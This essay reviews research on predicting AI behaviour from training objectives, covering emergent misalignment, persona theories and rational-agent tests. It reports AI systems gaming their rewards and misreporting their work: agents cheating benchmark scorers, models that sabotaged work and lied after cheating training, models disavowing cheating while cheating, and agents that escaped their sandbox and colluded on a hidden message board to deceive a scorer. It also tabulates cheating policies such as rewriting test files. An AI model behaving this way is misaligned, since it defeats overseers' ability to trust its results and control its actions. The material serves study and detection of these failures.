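If fine-tuning makes the Assistant malicious, it should also describe itself differently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) examined this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets. They gave each resulting model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 other questions and counted the questions with at least one harmful answer.

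| Fine-tuning data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models in the first row behaved as the persona account suggests. The other three gave harmful answers while consistently identifying with the aligned system. When the model trained on insecure code was offered one of its own answers next to an alternative, it picked its own 14% of the time if that answer was harmful, compared with 97% if it was harmless.

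Weckauff and colleagues conclude that different datasets produce different personas, not one malicious character. A defender of the persona account could reply that a malicious character might lie about itself. That is possible, but the account would then fit both honest and dishonest self-descriptions and forecast neither. The researchers also found that separate directions in the models' internal activity tracked harmful behaviour and self-assessment. This shows how the two can fail to match, but because it was true of all the models, it doesn't explain why they failed to match in only half the cases.

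### Collapse, or no persona at all

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to represent characters. The persona account holds instead that the Assistant shifts towards a darker character while the model's other characters stay intact. If Costa and Vicente are right, the model should also become worse at playing unrelated characters assigned by a prompt.

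In the test, each model answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas, ten times per question. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, with the paper's measure of consistency falling by an average of 75% across the four model families. The models still did about as well as before on a general knowledge test, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

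Much of this change isn't specific to harmful data. Training on secure code raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%, a rise more than half as large as the full increase, and reduced consistency by 60% on average. Qwen3's internal activity varied less across persona prompts after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, but the comparison used only one training run for each. Costa and Vicente say collapse may accompany a shift in the Assistant's character, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

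Other explanations don't need a persona. Nadaf describes an accumulation account in which training adjusts whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. Costa and Vicente also cite a finding that a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts harmful answers afterwards. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced a different relationship between distance and harmful answers, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning causes a general switch to such a character.

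| Account | What it predicts that others don't |
|---|---|
| Persona selection | The same code has different effects depending on what it implies about its author |
| Collapse of personas | Unrelated characters that the model plays become cruder and less consistent |
| Accumulation | Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects dilutes the effect |

Nadaf tested the persona account, which the paper calls the inference account, against the accumulation account on Qwen2.5-14B. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf recorded the model's internal activity on identical answers, presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. The two sets of recordings differed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions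 changed nothing. Adding them to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased the misalignment.

These results favour the persona account because they suggest that a shared structure existed before the harmful training. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which may explain part of the protection. The persona account requires the directions to date from pre-training, but Nadaf extracted them from a model that had already been post-trained, so they may have formed later.

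Nadaf also came close to a real forecast by measuring the direction of the first training step and calculating how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to each group of unrelated questions. The results correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured later in training. However, most of this correlation reflected how easily the answers to particular questions shift under any fine-tuning, and the correlation also held for the educational version of the code.

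The first training step on insecure code raised that probability more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, as the persona account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the total effect, and a first step on harmless chat raised the probability even more. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A forecast based on the persona account would have been wrong about which version would do more damage to this model.

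## Can the objective stand in for mechanisms too complex to list?

Forecasts from the objective have been most accurate for small networks, whose circuits researchers can also trace. But the people who want to rely on objectives mostly want to predict large models, whose circuits are hardest to trace. They argue that a large model contains more circuits than anyone could list, while its training objective stays short enough to write down at any size. They also argue that more capable models should come closer to the optimum, because extra capacity and training remove the limits that kept small networks away from it. Feder and Urbanke's transformers fit this second premise on hidden encodings, where two layers roughly matched the cruder ideal and eight layers nearly matched the full one. If both premises hold in general, normative forecasts improve as models grow and mechanistic forecasts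 become impractical.

### What a full mechanistic account would take

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. An analyst has to divide the network into parts, work out what each part does and test those descriptions. Dividing it is already difficult. Llama-3-8B, a modest model by current standards, has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than half a million pairs, and heads aren't natural units. Single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated features, and some representations seem to span several layers. The function of a part can also be hard to recognise. A small transformer learned to do clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform, which researchers understood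 only in retrospect. The paper concluded that the field still had a long way to go before it achieved most of its goals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize. Researchers can already read every weight and compute the output for any input, but they lack a much shorter description that still predicts the output, and there may not be one.

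The first premise is right about complete accounts, but a forecast seldom needs one. Huang and colleagues forecast a model's errors about prices from one known mechanism, without listing anything else in the model. A partial account can fail if another mechanism takes over on unfamiliar inputs, as may have happened in the bracket networks that fell back on the first symbol.

### Do capable models act more rationally?

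Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it helps to treat a language model as a rational agent with beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of the party game Werewolf in which a particular player might be a werewolf, and descriptions of social-science experiments whose results the model had to guess. For each case, they asked for 16 separate responses: three probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

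If a model has a belief about the patient, all 16 responses should reflect that same belief. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another might tell it that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test, and a third might offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Anyone who weighs expected gains and losses should answer yes to all three if the probability is above 20% and no if it is below.

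Smolin and Wilder represent the belief about each case by one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. In their most demanding tests, they assume that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes})=\alpha+\beta\left[\operatorname{logit}(z)-\operatorname{logit}(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold that the prompt implies, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all three kinds of prompt. Suppose the belief is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is zero. If $\beta$ is 5, the model answers yes 94% of the time, and if $\beta$ is 1, only 63% of the time. A perfectly rational agent would always answer yes. The simple form matters, because one number can encode any behaviour at all if the curves that link it to the responses can take any shape. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves bend more freely, made no detectable difference to the forecasts.

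The researchers inferred $z$ from some of a model's responses to a case and then forecast its other responses to the same case. They scored the forecasts by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly, where 0.5 is chance. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the forecasts explained 60% to 90% of the variance in responses. Scores were much lower for weaker models. The researchers also made zero-shot forecasts, fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without any examples of the kind of prompt, the domain, or both. For the most capable models, AUROCs were still close to 1 and these forecasts explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the zero-shot forecasts were much less accurate than those fitted with examples from the same setting.

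A single probability stated by a capable model had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent between equivalent prompts. For example, they often needed a higher probability before they would accept a bet, while the strongest model showed little of this effect.

This is good evidence that rationality becomes a better assumption as models improve, at least for one-off decisions. It is much weaker evidence about training objectives. Smolin and Wilder took the belief from the model's own responses and the threshold from the prompt, not from the training data or the loss, so a model that mistook every healthy patient for a sick one and acted accordingly could be just as predictable. The formula had not been fitted to the zero-shot domain, but the language model's training text probably included plenty about kidney disease.

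Another experiment suggests a limit on how well anyone could forecast a model's answer before it starts to reason. The researchers had two of the models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model wrote. Forecasts were usually better when they used responses that followed the same reasoning.

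The second premise also has counterexamples. The largest Pythia model was still far from the empirical ideal on ambiguous contexts, and in Samanta and colleagues' coin-flip tests, larger models often overshot where smaller ones had undershot. Greater capability reduces some departures from an ideal, but we can't assume it removes them all.

### Several objectives and no computable optimum

Modern assistants are trained on several objectives in sequence. They learn to predict text, then to imitate chosen answers, then to earn reward, and an early stage can change the effect of a later one. Model Spec Midtraining, a method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaches a model the content of the document that sets out how it should behave, which changes how the model generalizes from the alignment training that follows. An analyst who knew only the objective of the alignment training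 would have to forecast the same behaviour with or without midtraining.

The wording of training prompts can matter as much as the reward. In another Anthropic experiment, a model received hints about how to cheat and then trained on real programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to deceive people and sabotage work. It did so much more often when the training prompts strictly forbade cheating than when they allowed it, although cheating earned reward either way. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming.

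Sometimes the objective is itself a neural network. Developers often train a reward model to imitate human ratings and use its scores as the reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more, OpenAI used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, and the habit spread. Someone with access to the reward model could have forecast this, but only by finding out how it scores unfamiliar answers, which is again the problem of predicting how a neural network behaves out of distribution.

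Even a single, known objective may have an optimum that nobody can calculate. The accurate forecasts for Markov chains were possible because Feder and Urbanke could compute the optimum, which for hidden encodings meant averaging over 259 million tables. A language model's loss is also simple to write down, but computing its optimum would require averaging over everything that could have produced a piece of text. Analysts can therefore make only rough forecasts, such as that models will do better on questions with probable answers.

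Results from small networks may not transfer either. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of which tasks transformers can solve. The theories reason from the architecture, which is another way to avoid listing circuits. None matched the observed successes and failures. Theories in which each attention head looks at exactly one position predict that transformers can't tell whether a string has more ones than zeros, yet small transformers learned to do this and handled longer strings too. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, because training may not find a solution that exists. Pretrained language models also behaved differently from small transformers trained from scratch, and Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of pretrained models has to include their data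 and training.

Finally, good average performance only weakly limits behaviour in rare situations, and some rare failures are serious. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An analyst who knew that the agents had been trained for high scores might have expected some cheating, but would be very unlikely to have predicted the bulletin board.

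### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, allows a rough test of the argument from scale. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. Each of 20 models worked through 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data. Faisal describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

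| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra may be due to chance, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

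What would a forecast from the objective have been? The simplest version is that developers reward agents for passing checks, that cheating is often the easiest way to pass, and that the strongest models are closest to the optimum and should therefore cheat most. That forecast would have been badly wrong about GPT-6.2 Astra. But a more careful calculation gives a different answer. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of response $y$ to task $x$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, the optimum is

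$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}$$

At this optimum, training has multiplied the odds of rewarded responses by a fixed factor without changing the proportions among equally rewarded ones. Suppose the reward for passing is 1, the factor is 1,000, and the starting model cheats in 1% of attempts and passes whenever it cheats.

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Cheating at the optimum if nobody notices | Cheating at the optimum if every cheat scores zero |
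|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.5% |

On easy tasks, honest work and cheating earn the same reward, so cheating stays about as rare as it was at the start. On hard tasks, cheating becomes the main strategy unless the scorer detects it. A model that programs better therefore cheats less, even though the reward doesn't favour honesty. The result also depends on how often the starting model cheats. If it cheated once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100, the 83% in the last row would be about 5%.

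Every rate that Gray Swan measured falls between the extremes of this table. To forecast a model's rate, an analyst would need to know how often its starting version cheated, how hard its training tasks were, and how often the scorer caught and penalised cheating. Developers disclose very little of this. A low rate could mean that a company changed its objective, repaired its training tasks or started from a more honest model, or that its training generalised well for reasons the objective doesn't cover. The figures are therefore evidence against the simple forecast, but we can't tell from them whether a fully informed forecast would have been right.

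Experiments with known rewards show some of the same dependence. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit flawed rewards in all four scenarios without being told to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, reports that models learned to exploit weak tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. One would expect this if the starting models hardly ever tried to cheat, since training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs.

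The effect of difficulty also has some support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, which suggests that post-training suppresses cheating mainly on tasks that models can solve honestly. The formula fits this result, but only after the fact. A low cheating rate on one set of tasks also doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% on CheatBench, a separate test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. This was the lowest figure on that test but well above the 4.1% from Gray Swan.

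### The same dispute about human minds

Psychologists will recognise the problem of an account that can produce any cheating rate once the analyst is free to choose the details. Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that Bayesian models of cognition have too few constraints, because modellers mostly ignored data on mental processes and seldom measured the environment to which they assumed people had adapted. Jones and Love compared this to behaviourism, which had also set mechanisms aside, and wanted researchers to develop rational and mechanistic accounts together. Bowers and Davis, who also objected to freely chosen priors, argued that Bayesian models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives.

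Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in 2012 that the critics had misunderstood what the models are for and had not compared the Bayesian framework with any specific alternative. They saw a Bayesian model more as a way of working out what a problem and a set of assumptions imply than as a claim that minds are optimal. Some of this work had already met the demand for measurement. In 2006, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to estimate quantities such as a film's total running time from how long it had been playing. They took the priors from real records instead of fitting them to people's answers. For most quantities, people's typical estimates were close to the Bayesian prediction.

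The critics' demands should be easier to meet for AI models than for people. A developer has the training text, the code that assigns rewards and copies of the model from each stage, whereas nobody has a record of everything that shaped a human mind. Companies keep this information secret, so outside analysts lack the constraints that Jones and Love asked for. The demand for rivals is also easy to meet. A forecast of an agent's cheating rate should at least do better than assuming the same rate as the developer's previous model. That rule would have predicted 14.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 if we count Opus 5 as its predecessor.

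The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an account of when assuming rational design predicts well. We can predict what a machine will do from its physics, from what its parts are for, or by treating it as an agent that does what is rational given its beliefs and goals. Dennett called these the physical, design and intentional stances. In his example, someone playing against a chess computer has no time to trace its circuits or program during the game, so it is more practical to expect a good move. This works as long as the program is good and runs properly. When it malfunctions, the opponent has to return to the design or the physics.

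Assuming that a chess player is rational doesn't always give a precise forecast. If only one move avoids checkmate, a good player will make it, but if five moves are equally good, the player could make any of them. The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study were mostly of the first kind, because a belief and a stated threshold together determine the right answer. A coding agent that can earn the same reward by honest work or by cheating is like the player with five equally good moves, so forecasting its choice requires some facts about how that agent works.

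### A combined procedure for a coding agent

Suppose an agent earns reward when its code passes the tests in a file. Its task is to write a function that returns whether a year is a leap year, and the file has tests for 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The analyst first uses the objective to list policies that earn full reward, then looks for inputs on which those policies differ.

| Policy | Tests in the file | Hidden test: 1900 (no) | Hidden test: 2028 (yes) | File wrongly demands yes for 2023 |
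|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the full leap-year rule | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Check only whether four divides the year | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Return yes only for years the file marks as leap years | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Write the full rule, but cheat if a test still fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Rewrite the test file to report success | Passes | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Passes |

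The objective is useful here because it excludes every policy that fails the file. If training had included hidden tests such as 2028, it would exclude the third policy as well. The objective doesn't distinguish among the policies that remain.

One extra test isn't enough to choose either, because on 1900 the honest mistake fails and the stored answers pass. EleutherAI had a related problem, since some programs that passed the weaker checks but failed the stricter ones were honest attempts with bugs. The faulty test in the last column is more revealing, because it is the only input in the table that separates an agent that always writes the full rule from one that cheats when it has to.

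The analyst can now run targeted experiments on a sample of tasks whose tests are faulty or impossible to pass. These experiments need a way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three: hidden tests, a language model that judges the agent's work, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Because monitors miss some cheating, Britain's AI Security Institute treats the rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds. The analyst can also remove a shortcut and see whether the score drops. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI did this with models that looked up benchmark answers online, and blocking the site that hosted many of the answers lowered performance by about 15%.

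Asking the agent what it would do is a weaker test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that disavowed cheating when asked and cheated anyway. Instructions may not help much either. MIRI lists a case in which the cheating rate rose from 80% with the original prompt to 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended.

An agent might also pursue the score itself, by whatever method earns it. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on tests for this, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. An analyst can test for it by keeping the task the same and changing what the prompt says about grading. An agent with a fixed habit of copying answers from the test file should keep copying them, whereas a reward-seeker should change its method to suit the new rule.

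Internal evidence can help choose between policies that behave alike on every familiar task. Adapting the method of Huang and colleagues, the analyst could find the directions in the agent's internal activity that carry the test file's expected answers, then swap the activity along those directions between two familiar tasks. If the agent writes different code even though the task description hasn't changed, it is probably using those answers. If the agent cheats only when honest work fails, this test is unlikely to work on easy tasks because the mechanism may be inactive there, so the analyst would have to examine tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. Huang and colleagues tested their method on much simpler tasks, so its accuracy for coding agents is unknown.

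Before running the remaining tasks, the analyst writes down which policy the agent follows and how often it will cheat. Suppose the agent cheated in none of 300 trial tasks with faulty tests. An agent with a true cheating rate of 1% would get that result about 5% of the time, so a forecast of less than 1% is reasonable for new tasks of the same kind. Over 100,000 such tasks, that forecast still allows for nearly 1,000 cheats.
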